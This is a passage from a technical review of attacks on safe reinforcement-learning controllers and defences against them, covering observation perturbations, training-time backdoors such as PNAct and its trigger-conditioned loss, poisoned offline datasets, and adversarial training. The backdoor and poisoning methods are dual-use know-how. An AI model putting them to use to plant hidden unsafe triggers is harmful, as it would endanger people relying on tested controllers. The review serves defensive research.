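| 3 | 89.6 | 14.9 |

For an attack on every step, their bound on the added cost has a further term that grows with m³ε². With three compromised agents and the same numbers, the bound is about 275,000, although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1. Their appendix also gives a bound for an attack that stops after K steps. This bound has no m³ε² term and is about 9,000 even if the attack never stops, which is still far too large to be useful.

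### How the measured damage grows

An upper bound limits the damage an attack can do but does not predict the actual damage. That damage can grow more slowly than the bound, or more quickly while it is still far below the bound. In the junction example, attacking the second car raises the added risk sixfold, from 4 to 24 percentage points, whereas a quadratic rule would predict a fourfold rise.

On the hand task, the added cost relative to an attack on one agent was:

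| Attack and team | One agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quadratic growth | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Linear growth | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| MinMax-C on MAPPO-Lag | 1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| MinMax-C on MACPO | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| MinMax-C on WCMASAC | 1 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| MinMax-C on HASAC-Lag | 1 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| MinMax-R on MAPPO-Lag | 1 | 3.8 | 25.8 |

Under MinMax-C, cost did not grow quadratically for any of the four teams. Under MinMax-R, MAPPO-Lag's cost grew much faster than the quadratic rule predicts, but it started at only 0.5, so a small error in that starting value would greatly change the ratios.

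Roughly linear growth on this task could also occur without any coupling between the agents, because the cost depends on the position of a single finger. If one of the six agents controls that finger, a random choice of m agents includes that agent with probability m/6. The mean cost over many such choices could then rise in proportion to m.

Zhu and colleagues infer from their bound that compromising more agents (raising m) may do more harm than enlarging the perturbation (raising ε). On the running robot, the safety cost for two of the teams depended more on m than on ε, and it did not always rise with ε. But each extra agent gives the attacker another set of coordinates to change, so the total perturbation also grows. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both small perturbations of all agents and larger perturbations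 of a single agent. Measuring safety cost under both, with the total perturbation held equal, would show whether an attacker gains more by perturbing several agents slightly or one agent heavily.

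## Can the violation be planted during training?

All the attacks described so far exploit weaknesses in a policy that was trained without tampering. An attacker who can interfere with training can create a weakness instead, usually a backdoor. A policy with a backdoor behaves safely until a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears, and then it acts unsafely.

### What the attacker must control, and when

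An attack on a trained policy usually needs a new perturbation at each step. An attacker who plants a backdoor during training only has to present the trigger after deployment, and the trigger can be the same every time.

In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a user who pays another company to train a policy or downloads a trained one. The attacker controls the whole training process and hands over a backdoored policy that passes ordinary tests. An attacker who can alter the network after honest training can also add a backdoor then. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes an earlier attack, InfrectroRL, that does this by editing the network's parameters directly, without any data.

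### How PNAct teaches two behaviours

The name PNAct refers to positive and negative action samples. The attacker first trains two reference policies. The unsafe one uses PPO and ignores cost, while the safe one uses PPO-Lagrangian or one of two similar algorithms, TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO. The attacker then trains the policy that the user will receive:

1. A schedule decides whether the trigger is present in the episode.
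2. At each step, both reference policies propose an action.
3. If the trigger is present, the unsafe action is the positive sample and the safe action is the negative one. Otherwise, the roles are reversed.
4. Training moves the new policy's action towards the positive sample and away from the negative one.

For continuous actions, with squared error as the measure of distance, the loss to minimise is

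λ · (a − a⁺)² − (1 − λ) · (a − a⁻)²

where a is the policy's action, a⁺ and a⁻ are the positive and negative samples, and λ is a fixed weight (not the Lagrange multiplier). If λ is above 0.5, the loss is smallest at

a = a⁺ + (a⁺ − a⁻) · (1 − λ) / (2λ − 1)

The policy therefore learns to overshoot the positive sample. Suppose the safe policy steers 10 degrees away from a hazard, the unsafe policy only 4, and λ is 0.8. The new policy learns to steer 12 degrees away without the trigger, which is more cautious than the safe policy, and 2 degrees away with it, which is more reckless than the unsafe policy. If λ is 0.5 or less, the loss has no minimum, and training would push the action as far as the controls allow.

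The full loss also trains a reward critic and a cost critic, but it does not include the cost limit. The new policy is safe without the trigger because it imitates a safe policy.

### Cost and reward with and without the trigger

Guo and colleagues tested PNAct on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in which a car, a simple point robot or a four-legged Ant must reach a goal without entering any of eight hazards. Five vases stand at random positions. The trigger is an arrangement with one vase at the centre of the map and the other four one unit away from it, one in each direction. The attacker moves the vases themselves, so the robot's sensors report the scene correctly.

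The cost limit was 25. When about one training episode in ten contained the trigger, the means over 100 test episodes were:

| Task | Safe reference policy | Cost without trigger | Cost with trigger | Reward without trigger | Reward with trigger |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CarGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 21.1 | 32.1 | 15.0 | 21.0 |
| CarGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.6 | 37.8 | 17.5 | 26.5 |
| CarGoal | RCPO | 16.3 | 41.9 | 18.0 | 24.7 |
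| PointGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 12.9 | 30.0 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| PointGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 24.9 | 48.1 | 19.8 | 23.2 |
| PointGoal | RCPO | 22.6 | 45.9 | 15.9 | 21.7 |
| AntGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 22.1 | 43.3 | 10.8 | 31.1 |
| AntGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 21.0 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 33.6 |
| AntGoal | RCPO | 19.7 | 27.8 | 25.1 | 34.3 |

All nine policies met the limit without the trigger and exceeded it with the trigger. Vases are also obstacles, so moving them might have changed the cost even for a policy without a backdoor. Guo and colleagues checked this by testing the reference policies with the same arrangement. The arrangement changed the mean cost of the safe reference policies by at most 3.2 and that of the backdoored policies by 8.1 to 25.6, so the backdoor accounts for most of the rise.

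The reward rose in every row because the unsafe reference policy seeks reward without regard to cost, like the tempting policies behind the MR attack. The backdoored policies imitate these reference policies, which also limits how far they exceed the cost limit. With the vases in the trigger arrangement, the reference policies had mean costs of 48 to 55, about twice the limit. An attacker could probably cause more violations by making the backdoored policy imitate one trained to maximise cost, but the reward might then fall noticeably.

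In a test without the trigger, the backdoored policy could look safer than the reference policy. Four of the nine safe reference policies exceeded the cost limit of 25, while all nine backdoored policies in the table stayed below it, usually with slightly less reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that the negative samples lower the cost, which fits the overshoot in the loss.

### How much of the training the attacker altered

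Guo and colleagues call a backdoor effective if the cost with the trigger exceeds both the cost without it and the cost limit. They call it stealthy if the trigger does not lower the reward and the policy stays within the limit without the trigger. They varied the share of episodes with the trigger from about one in 5 to one in 25, and 40 of the 45 resulting policies met both definitions. The other five all had the trigger in one episode in 20 or fewer. On AntGoal with TRPO-Lagrangian, the cost with the trigger fell from 41.7 when one episode in 5 contained it to 24.7, just below the limit, when one in 25 did.

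A yes-or-no definition of success can make a negligible effect look like a successful attack. One PointGoal policy counted as both effective and stealthy with a mean cost of 24.99 without the trigger and 25.78 with it. If the published spread of about 30 is a standard deviation, the standard error of the difference is about 4, so chance could easily explain the 0.79 increase.

### The earlier backdoor based on temporal logic

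In 2024, Jiang, Liu and Kong planted a backdoor in controllers trained from signal temporal logic (*Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*). They later designed the Safety Violation Attack, in which the attacker falsifies sensor readings and rewards during training, for example by supplying a corrupted simulator. An attacker who can also replace the victim's actions is called "strong", and one who can't is called "weak". Neither needs to know the learning algorithm.

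The attack has two kinds of trigger. An active trigger requires the attacker to falsify an observation after deployment, in this case by setting an acceleration reading to 5. A passive trigger is a situation that occurs naturally, here coming within 0.3 units of an unsafe region, so the attacker does not have to act after deployment.

During training, the attacker changes the reward in three ways:

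- When the robot enters a trigger state, the attacker subtracts a penalty of 50, so that the policy does not learn to seek out the trigger.
- While it stays there, its reward is the robustness of the reversed specification, which asks it to miss the goal and enter a hazard.
- When it violates the safety constraint, it receives a reward of 50.

Jiang and colleagues derive a minimum penalty. With γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed 99 times the size of the most negative robustness value in any trigger state. A penalty of 50 is therefore large enough only if no trigger state has a robustness value below about −0.5, and a robot far from its goal can easily have a lower one. The evidence that 50 is enough comes mainly from the experiments.

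They trained a point robot on four Safety Gym tasks for 10 million steps. With at most 2% of those steps poisoned, the episode violation rates were:

| Task | Strong active, with / without trigger | Weak active, with / without trigger | Strong passive | Weak passive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Goal | 60.0% / 13.0% | 50.6% / 11.3% | 51.4% | 41.2% |
| Circle | 49.6% / 10.6% | 40.8% / 12.2% | 36.8% | 28.8% |
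| Push | 97.8% / 26.8% | 48.4% / 24.2% | 99.4% | 83.2% |
| Button | 90.2% / 30.0% | 77.2% / 20.1% | 90.4% | 89.2% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the steps was enough for the strong passive backdoor to cause violations in 85.6% of Push episodes.

These backdoors may be hard to hide, because the poisoned robot broke its safety rule in 30% of Button episodes even without the trigger and might fail an acceptance test. Jiang and colleagues give no violation rate for policies trained without poisoning, so it is unclear how much of the 30% came from the poisoning. The rate was 21.0% with 0.5% of steps poisoned, which suggests that the poisoning contributed.

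A passive trigger is even easier to discover, because any test that brings the robot close to a hazard will set it off. Jiang and colleagues judge its stealth by whether the robot still makes normal progress towards its goal when away from hazards, but a count of violations would still reveal the backdoor.

Guo and colleagues object that this method needs a separate formal specification for each task. PNAct doesn't need one, but its attacker must control the whole training process.

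### Triggers on physical robots

Other recent backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning require less access. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), the attacker controls the simulator but can neither see nor change the agent's rewards. The researchers report the first backdoor to transfer from a simulator to real robot hardware. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) uses printed patterns as triggers on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and assumes the attacker can influence only some of the robot's sensors.

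A printed pattern reaches the policy through the camera, whereas Fan and colleagues had to alter their robot's encoded image directly. Neither paper focuses on agents with a cost limit, so their results are evidence that physical triggers can work but don't show how far a constrained agent would exceed its limit.

### Poisoned recordings with false cost labels

Offline safe RL trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, without interacting with the environment, so an attacker who contributes recordings can make dangerous behaviour look safe. In *Safe-RULE*, Jiang, Zhu and Kong (2026) trained an adversary to produce high-cost trajectories, relabelled the cost as zero, kept the recorded reward high, and added the trajectories to the dataset. They then measured the safety cost of the trained policies.

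A small share of false recordings can have a large effect where honest ones are scarce. Suppose 2 of 95 honest trajectories cross a hazard and record a cost of 1 each. If an attacker adds 5 crossings with a recorded cost of 0, the average recorded cost of a crossing falls from 1 to 2/7, or about 0.29, although only 5% of the dataset is false.

The mean costs after training with 5% and 15% poisoned data were:

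| Algorithm | PointGoal | CarCircle | AntVelocity | PointPush |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BCQ-Lag | 31.1 / 69.0 | 88.8 / 136.2 | 50.8 / 74.2 | 35.7 / 14.5 |
| BEAR-Lag | 208.0 / 262.1 | 64.6 / 94.1 | 101.3 / 520.3 | 31.5 / 95.6 |
| COptiDICE | 64.3 / 45.3 | 94.1 / 90.7 | 108.0 / 39.8 | 31.5 / 37.7 |
| CPQ | 42.1 / 42.1 | 52.4 / 195.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.5 / 0.0 |

These policies have no trigger, so they are unsafe in ordinary use, and a simple test in the real environment could reveal the problem. More poison did not always cause more violations. On AntVelocity, poisoning ruined the CPQ policies, leaving them with a reward of about −3,000, but they had zero cost because they did not exceed the speed limit. The published costs have no error ranges, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

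The researchers then tried to remove the damage by training each policy further to treat the poisoned trajectories as costly and unrewarding. For BEAR-Lag on PointGoal with 5% poison, this lowered the cost from 208.0 to 8.9. But the defender has to know which trajectories are poisoned to use this method.

Much of the other recent work on poisoned offline data concerns reward instead of safety cost. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker's stated goal is low cumulative reward. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee that performance falls by no more than half when up to 7% of the data is poisoned, but their guarantees cover actions and reward, not cumulative safety cost. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026),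 in *CS-GBA*, attack algorithms they call "safety-constrained", by which they mean that the algorithms avoid actions missing from the data, and they did not measure safety cost.

### Why ε does not describe a backdoor

In their 2024 paper, Jiang and colleagues use ε for the share of training steps that the attacker may poison, not for the size of an observation error. Their ε = 0.02 therefore allows the attacker to poison up to 200,000 of 10 million steps, but it does not measure the size of the trigger.

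A limit on observation errors would not describe these triggers well either. The vases in PNAct and the passive trigger involve no false readings, so their perturbation is zero. The acceleration trigger replaces a reading with a fixed value, no matter how far that value is from the true one. A policy could respond safely to every error of up to 0.05 and still contain a backdoor that a larger change sets off.

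The share of altered training data is also an incomplete measure of attack strength, because some data influence the policy more than others. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 5% of the recorded steps for a simulated two-legged walker. The trigger lowered the reward to 2,972 when they chose the steps at random, and from 3,430 to 452 when they chose the steps with the largest errors in predicted value. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly argues that a fixed limit on changes to each sample is inefficient, and gives the attacker one budget for the whole dataset.

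With 10% of the steps poisoned, the walker's reward under the trigger fell further, to 213, but its reward without the trigger also fell, to 2,382. Poisoning more data may therefore do more damage but make the backdoor easier to notice.

The attack's effect also depends on the trigger's timing. The reward of 452 came from showing the trigger every 10 steps. Showing it every 20 steps left the reward at 3,166, while a single burst of five consecutive steps lowered it to 1,973. In PNAct, the trigger was present throughout the episode. Testers therefore need to report how often and for how long the trigger appears, along with the safety cost and reward with and without it.

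A backdoor's strength also depends on the range of signals that activate it. If a slightly different arrangement of vases also worked, the attacker could place them less precisely, but an ordinary test would be more likely to activate the backdoor by accident. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, which uses the movements of nearby cars as triggers, addresses this by also training the victim on similar movements that should not activate the backdoor. The main PNAct results compare the exact arrangement only with random ones, so they do not show how precisely an attacker would have to place the vases.

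## Do agents trained against attacks stay within their limits?

A policy trained only on accurate observations isn't trained to handle false ones. Designers can use adversarial training, in which the policy acts on observations that an attacker has perturbed, or state-adversarial regularisation, which penalises the policy for changing its output under attack. Both methods can greatly reduce violations, but most of the policies that Liu and colleagues defended still exceeded their cost limit under at least one attack, and many also earned much less reward.

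### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training keeps the objective of safe RL but measures both quantities under attack:

maximise R(π under attack) subject to C(π under attack) ≤ κ, for every attack within the budget

Nobody can train against every attack, so Liu and colleagues use either MC or MR. Each round of training has five steps:

1. **Collect attacked episodes.** The attacker perturbs each observation, the policy acts on the result, and the simulator records the true reward and cost.
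2. **Update the policy.** PPO-Lagrangian improves the policy on these episodes, pairing each action with the false observation that led to it.
3. **Update the multiplier.** The weight λ rises if the cost under attack exceeds the limit κ, and falls if it is lower.
4. **Refit the critics.** The policy has changed, so the reward and cost critics need new estimates before they can guide the next round of attacks.
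5. **Enlarge the budget.** The perturbation budget ε grows linearly to its final value. A strong attack at the start could stop the policy from exploring and spoil the training.

This procedure makes the policy more cautious even when nobody is attacking it. With a budget of 0.05, a position reading of 5.90 could come from any true position between 5.85 and 5.95. The policy cannot distinguish these positions, so it learns to turn early enough for the worst case and earns less reward when the reading is accurate.

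Liu and colleagues prove that a policy which meets its limit under the MC attack also meets it under every other attack with the same budget. The guarantee holds for the ideal MC attack but not for the practical version used in training, whose predictions assume that the attack is about to stop. Their guarantee for the MR attack is weaker even in theory. If a policy meets the limit under MR, an attack cannot turn it into a tempting policy but could still make it break its constraint while earning little reward.

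### How state-adversarial regularisation differs

Zhang and colleagues developed this method for ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy drives with accurate observations, and the attacker then computes a false observation for each recorded state. Training adds the penalty

β · D_KL[π(· | o) ‖ π(· | o + δ)]

to the usual loss, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The update treats the response to the true observation as fixed and moves the response to the false one towards it. The original method uses MAD to find the false observations, and Liu and colleagues added versions that use MC and MR.

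The penalty, like the MAD attack's objective, depends only on how much the action distribution changes, not on whether the change is dangerous. Training adjusts the multiplier λ using only the cost of unattacked episodes, so it doesn't enforce the limit under attack. Attacks also never push the car off course during training, so the policy isn't trained to recover when they do.

Regularisation with the stronger attacks sometimes prevented the policy from learning its task. In 4 of 12 combinations of task and attack, the MC or MR version earned less than 30% of the undefended policy's reward. Liu and colleagues explain that MR looks for false observations that resemble high-reward states, and that the penalty then makes the policy act in those states as it would in less rewarding ones. As a result, the policy never learns to use the high-reward states.

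### Results against the original attacks

In the 2023 tests, each policy faced attacks with the same budget as in training. On Car-Circle, with ε = 0.05 and a cost limit of 5, the mean clean rewards and the mean costs under attack were:

| Training method | Clean reward | Random | MAD | AMAD | MC | MR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 447 | 29.56 | 4.91 | 21.85 | 38.56 | 89.23 |
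| Training on random noise | 430 | 2.14 | 103.52 | 41.85 | 70.90 | 95.23 |
| Regularisation with MAD | 436 | 5.12 | 17.38 | 7.48 | 126.30 | 94.19 |
| Regularisation with MC | 439 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 91.07 | 87.62 |
| Regularisation with MR | 420 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 99.30 | 83.89 |
| Adversarial training with MC | 270 | 0.01 | 4.40 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 8.99 |
| Adversarial training with MR | 275 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 2.21 | 1.66 |

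Under the MC attack, the policy adversarially trained with MC had a cost of 1.44, while the policy regularised with MC had a cost of 91.07. Random noise, MAD and AMAD barely affected the regularised policy, so a tester who used only those three attacks would have judged it very safe.

Training on random noise protected the car against noise but increased its cost under all four directed attacks, including from 4.91 to 103.52 under MAD. A defence can therefore make a policy more vulnerable to attacks it was not trained on.

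Policies trained against the MC attack kept their cost at 3.0 or less under that attack on all six robot tasks. But under the MR attack, the same policies exceeded the cost limit on five tasks, with mean costs between 5.3 and 13.5. They stayed within the limit under all five attacks only on Car-Run, while policies trained against MR did so on Car-Run, Ant-Run and Car-Circle.

Yan and Sun (2024), in *Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV*, applied these methods to a simulated Toyota hybrid car on a standard European driving cycle. The controller had to save fuel while keeping the battery's charge within a permitted range, and the attacks falsified its charge and speed readings. They report that six of the seven training approaches solved the problem when the readings were perturbed. The random-noise test resembles ordinary measurement error, but they concede that the directed attacks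 are far from present conditions. Such attacks would become possible if the controller ran in the cloud and exchanged its readings over a network.

### The price in reward

Adversarial training with MC reduced clean reward on all six tasks. The policies kept the following shares of the undefended policies' reward:

| Task | Share of clean reward kept |
|---|---:|
| Car-Run | 90% |
| Ant-Run | 88% |
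| Drone-Run | 76% |
| Ant-Circle | 65% |
| Car-Circle | 60% |
| Drone-Circle | 44% |

The loss was larger on the Circle tasks, perhaps because a robot that avoids the edge of the strip also stays further from the rewarded circle.

Adversarial training seems to protect the car on Car-Run partly by making it drive more slowly. Reward on this task mostly measures progress along the corridor. The MC attack raised the undefended car's reward from 561 to 625 and the adversarially trained car's from 506 to 553. The attack therefore still sped up the trained car considerably, but that car was slower to begin with, and its mean cost stayed at zero.

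Slower or more timid behaviour does not explain all of the protection. On Car-Circle, controllers trained with FOCOPS earned a clean reward of 304 without adversarial training and 306 after adversarial training with MR. Adversarial training reduced their cost from 31.25 to 1.64 under the MC attack and from 48.88 to 0.82 under the MR attack. However, these controllers had less reward to lose than the undefended PPO-Lagrangian controllers, which earned 447.

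Training also takes longer, because the attacker must search for a perturbation at every step. With four processors per agent, Liu and colleagues report training times from 4 hours for Car-Run to 7 days for Ant-Circle. They warn that the method could require too much computation for real robots and might be unstable on complex problems with many inputs.

### The 2026 test of the released policies

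Fan and colleagues tested defended policies released by Liu's group with their demonstration-guided attack, which does not use the victim's network or critics. With ε = 0.10, the mean costs were:

| Training method | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Training on random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Adversarial training with MC | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
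| Adversarial training with MR | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Regularisation with MAD | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularisation with MC | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regularisation with MR | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

The excluded policy earned almost no reward even without an attack. Of the other 17 defended policies, only two had a mean cost below 5, and both were trained using regularisation with MC. Adversarial training with MC had been the more protective of the two on Car-Circle in 2023, but now it resulted in a cost of 65.1.

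The regularised policy's low cost is consistent with its earlier failure. In 2023, policies of this kind resisted every attack that did not use the critics, and the demonstration-guided attack does not use them. Fan and colleagues did not report testing the defended policies under MC or MR, so the regularised policy might still fail against those attacks. When they gave their own attack access to the regularised policy's network, the cost rose from 0.8 to 7.5, which is above the limit but far below the 100.7 that the same kind of attack caused on an undefended car.

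The larger budget may explain much of the failure of adversarial training. Liu and colleagues trained their cars with a final budget of 0.05 and their drones with 0.025. If the released policies used those values, the new test doubled the budget for cars and quadrupled it for drones. The regularised policies would have faced the same increase, yet one of them did much better, so the budget cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps a policy that barely responds to small errors also responds little to somewhat larger ones. Adversarial training allows sharp responses as long as they are safe within the training budget.

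Fan and colleagues ran the test at ε = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, but they report the cost of each defended policy only for 0.10. The costs at 0.05 would help separate the effect of the attack from that of the budget.

They also tested only one policy for each combination of task and training method, whereas the 2023 figures are averages over five training runs. On Car-Circle, the policy regularised with MAD had a cost of 56.1, not far below the costs of the adversarially trained policies. Much of regularisation's advantage on that task therefore depends on one policy with a cost of 0.8, and another training run might give a different result.

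The Drone-Run results leave it unclear whether adversarial training made the drone easier to attack. Under attack, the adversarially trained drones had costs of 108.2 and 210.3, compared with 65.6 for the undefended one. But 65.6 understates how vulnerable the undefended drone is, because the same attack caused a cost of 267.1 when it used that drone's own network. Fan and colleagues give no matching figure for the adversarially trained drones. The quality of the attacker's models does not obviously explain the difference in costs, since their errors were about the same for defended and undefended victims.

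The two studies show that adversarial training can lose much of its protection when both the attack and the budget change, but they do not establish which method is safer in general. To compare the methods properly, a tester would have to run MC, MR and the demonstration-guided attack on the same policies, at both the training budget and a larger one.

Fan and colleagues report that the regularised drone had a lower cost in the new test on Drone-Run, but its clean reward was 553, compared with 1,137 for the undefended drone. A drone that makes so little progress is probably flying well below the speed limit, which would contribute to its low cost under attack.

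### Slower driving as a safety margin

A policy can also resist attacks without special training if it normally stays far enough from danger. Fan and colleagues attacked Car-Run controllers trained with FOCOPS. These controllers drove more slowly than the PPO-Lagrangian car and earned less reward without an attack (721 to 794, compared with 853). Attacks with budgets up to 0.10 caused no violations, even when they used the victim's own network.

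If the faster car travels just below the speed limit of 1.5, these rewards correspond to speeds of roughly 1.3 to 1.4, so an attack has to add 0.1 to 0.2 to the speed before the car incurs any cost. At ε = 0.20, the attack caused mean costs between 29 and 68, compared with 257 on the faster car.

This margin may not protect against stronger attacks. In the 2023 tests, FOCOPS controllers that had kept 91% of the PPO-Lagrangian reward on the same task had a mean cost of 27.0 under the MC attack with only ε = 0.05. The two studies may have used different controllers and episode lengths, but the earlier result is a reason not to assume that an agent with zero cost under one attack is safe in general.

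A designer could create such a margin by training the car with a lower speed limit, such as 1.3, and testing it against the real one. The difference would give the car room for error but reduce its reward by a predictable amount. Lowering the cost limit κ would not necessarily create a margin, because a car that stays just below the speed limit already satisfies any κ.

### Contaminating the recordings

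A company that publishes recordings of its controller could try to make them less useful to an attacker. Fan and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the observations or actions in their 20 recorded episodes, or by replacing 25% or 50% of the episodes with random behaviour. They then retrained the attacker's models on the altered recordings and attacked the unchanged victim agent.

On Car-Circle, contamination changed the cost of the attack to between 0.71 and 1.25 times its normal value, so it sometimes helped the attacker. It greatly increased the errors of the attacker's dynamics model and surrogate, but the learned safety score became better at separating violations from safe states, which may have made up for those errors.

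On Drone-Run, contamination raised the cost by a factor of 2.4 to 25 at the two smaller budgets. The increase started from a weak result, because the original attack had done worse than random noise at these budgets. The bad recordings may have happened to change the surrogate in a way that made the attack work better on this victim.

Contamination worked fairly consistently only on Drone-Circle, where the cost fell in 14 of 15 cases, to between 15% and 70% of its normal value. But contamination also made the recordings much less useful to honest users. A policy trained to imitate the clean recordings earned a reward of 740, while policies trained on the contaminated ones earned between −6 and 387.

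Keeping the defended controller's recordings secret would not be enough either. Fan and colleagues trained the attacker's models on recordings of undefended controllers, and the attack still caused higher cost than matched random noise in 40 of 54 tests against defended controllers.

### Temporally coupled attacks and TCRL

The usual budget does not restrict how much the error can change between steps. *TCRL* considers temporally coupled perturbations, in which the error at one step limits the error at the next. Its example is a light shining into a car's camera that slowly brightens, so the steering drifts without a sudden fault to trigger an alarm.

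If δ_t is the perturbation at step t, the rule is

‖δ_t − δ_{t−1}‖ ≤ ε̄_t, where ε̄_t = ε̄_{t−1} + α‖δ_{t−1}‖

The factor α is between 0 and 1. The permitted change, ε̄_t, can only grow, so the coupling may soon stop restricting the attacker. Suppose the overall budget is 0.05, the first permitted change is 0.01 and α is 0.5. An attacker who pushes the reading upwards as fast as possible reaches an error of 0.05 at the third step. By the sixth, the permitted change exceeds 0.10, so the error can go from −0.05 to 0.05 in a single step.

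To defend against such attacks, *TCRL* trains a cost critic that assumes the worst action at every future step:

1. It passes the whole range of permitted observations through the policy network, layer by layer, to find the lowest and highest value of each part of the action.
2. Within this range, it picks the action with the highest predicted cost.
3. It trains the critic to predict the immediate cost plus γ times the predicted cost of that worst action in the next state.
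4. It applies the cost limit to the worst-case prediction and adjusts a multiplier as PPO-Lagrangian does.

This critic predicts costs under a continuing attack, unlike the critic in the MC attack. The range of actions may include some that no permitted observation would produce, so even an exact calculation could overestimate the worst-case cost. However, the printed training formula takes the minimum predicted cost, while the definition requires the maximum. If the code also used the minimum, the critic would estimate the lowest cost under attack instead of the highest.

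Training also requires that the rewards the agent receives not be strongly correlated over time and that their distribution not change abruptly. These constraints are meant to stop an attacker from predicting the reward function from past rewards.

The following mean costs come from ten random seeds. The "Coupled" attack, from *TCRL*, tries to lower the reward and raise the cost at the same time.

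| Task | Attack | No defence | Adversarial training with MC | TCRL |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ball-Circle | MC | 76.36 | 8.58 | 15.56 |
| | Coupled | 75.44 | 25.32 | 3.84 |
| Ball-Run | MC | 10.59 | 4.58 | 6.62 |
| | Coupled | 241.54 | 29.32 | 1.56 |
| Car-Circle | MC | 25.58 | 2.74 | 7.58 |
| | Coupled | 2.72 | 2.80 | 2.38 |
| Car-Run | MC | 282 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| | Coupled | 30.78 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

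These results confirm that adversarial training with MC greatly reduces the agent's constraint cost under that attack. With a limit of 5, as in the 2023 tests, adversarial training kept the cost under MC within the limit on three of the four tasks, while TCRL did so only on Car-Run. Under the coupled attack, TCRL stayed below 5 on all four tasks, while adversarial training exceeded 5 on both ball tasks. Without an attack, TCRL earned 83% to 93% of the undefended policies' reward.

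TCRL's costs under MC suggest that its worst-case estimate was too low or that training did not fully enforce the limit. The critic's estimate is based on the worst action at each step and does not require successive perturbations to be similar. If that estimate were accurate and below 5, costs would stay below 5 under both MC and coupled attacks with the same budget.

The coupled attack was also far from the worst case for the TCRL policies. It is meant to minimise reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a fixed weight below 1. On Car-Run, it instead raised the reward from 760 to 900 while causing a cost of only 0.18. Leaving the observations unchanged would have given a lower value of this objective on Car-Run and, going by the mean results, on the other three tasks. The researchers attribute the higher reward to TCRL's defensive strategy, but poorly chosen perturbations would also explain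 it.

It is also unclear whether all the attacks had the same budget. The main text gives them the same ε, but a formula in the appendix caps the perturbation at ε̄_t, which grows during the episode. If the experiments followed the appendix, the coupled attack could have used larger perturbations than MC.

The worst-case cost constraint provided most of the defence's protection against violations. When the researchers removed it, the cost under the coupled attack rose to between 4.75 and 27.60. When they removed the two reward constraints instead, the cost stayed between 0 and 2.73, but the reward under attack fell by 8% to 29%.

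## What can an attack test not show?

A defended controller that stays within its cost limit under five attacks may still exceed it under a sixth. Safety depends on the worst-case cost, C*(ε), which is the highest expected cumulative cost that any attack with budget ε can cause. A test covers only the attacks that the tester ran, so the highest cost it measures is a lower bound on C*(ε), apart from sampling error.

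A successful attack is much more informative than a failed one. If the cost limit is 5 and an attack produces a mean cost of 40, the victim can break its constraint at the attack budget tested. If three attacks produce costs of 2, 3 and 4, the worst case is at least 4, but in a 300-step task it could be as high as 300. The regularised car agent of Liu and colleagues had a cost of at most 0.10 under three attacks, but 91.07 under the MC attack.

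*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide mainly for testing image classifiers, calls robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works. In that field, failed attacks have been weak evidence of robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) developed new attacks on thirteen defences that their designers had already evaluated, usually by finding an objective that a gradient search could follow. According to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), most proposed defences eventually proved ineffective against stronger attacks.

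### Larger budgets as a consistency check

Every perturbation within a budget of 0.06 is also within a budget of 0.08, so C*(0.08) cannot be lower than C*(0.06). If the measured cost falls as ε grows, either the search missed stronger perturbations or the fall is due to chance.

For example, Zhu and colleagues attacked a multi-agent team trained with WCMASAC on the hand-manipulation task, using several attack budgets (ε). With two or three compromised agents, both versions of their MinMax attack were strongest near ε = 0.06 and weaker at larger budgets. With one compromised agent, the peak was between 0.04 and 0.06.

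Some of this could be due to chance. With three compromised agents and ε = 0.06, MinMax-C had a mean cost of 26.3 and a standard deviation of 12.7. The difference between mean costs at two budgets would have a standard error of about 8 if each mean came from five independent runs, or about 1.8 if each came from 100 independent episodes. Costs peaked near the same budget under both versions of the attack, so chance alone is a less likely explanation. The other three teams' costs had no common peak and mostly fluctuated as ε changed.

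The attack's design could also produce a peak in harm. MinMax's choice of target action does not depend on ε. With a small budget, the attack may move the victim's action only part of the way towards the target. If the critic's estimates lead to a poor target, a partial move could be more dangerous than the full one, so a larger budget would reduce the harm.

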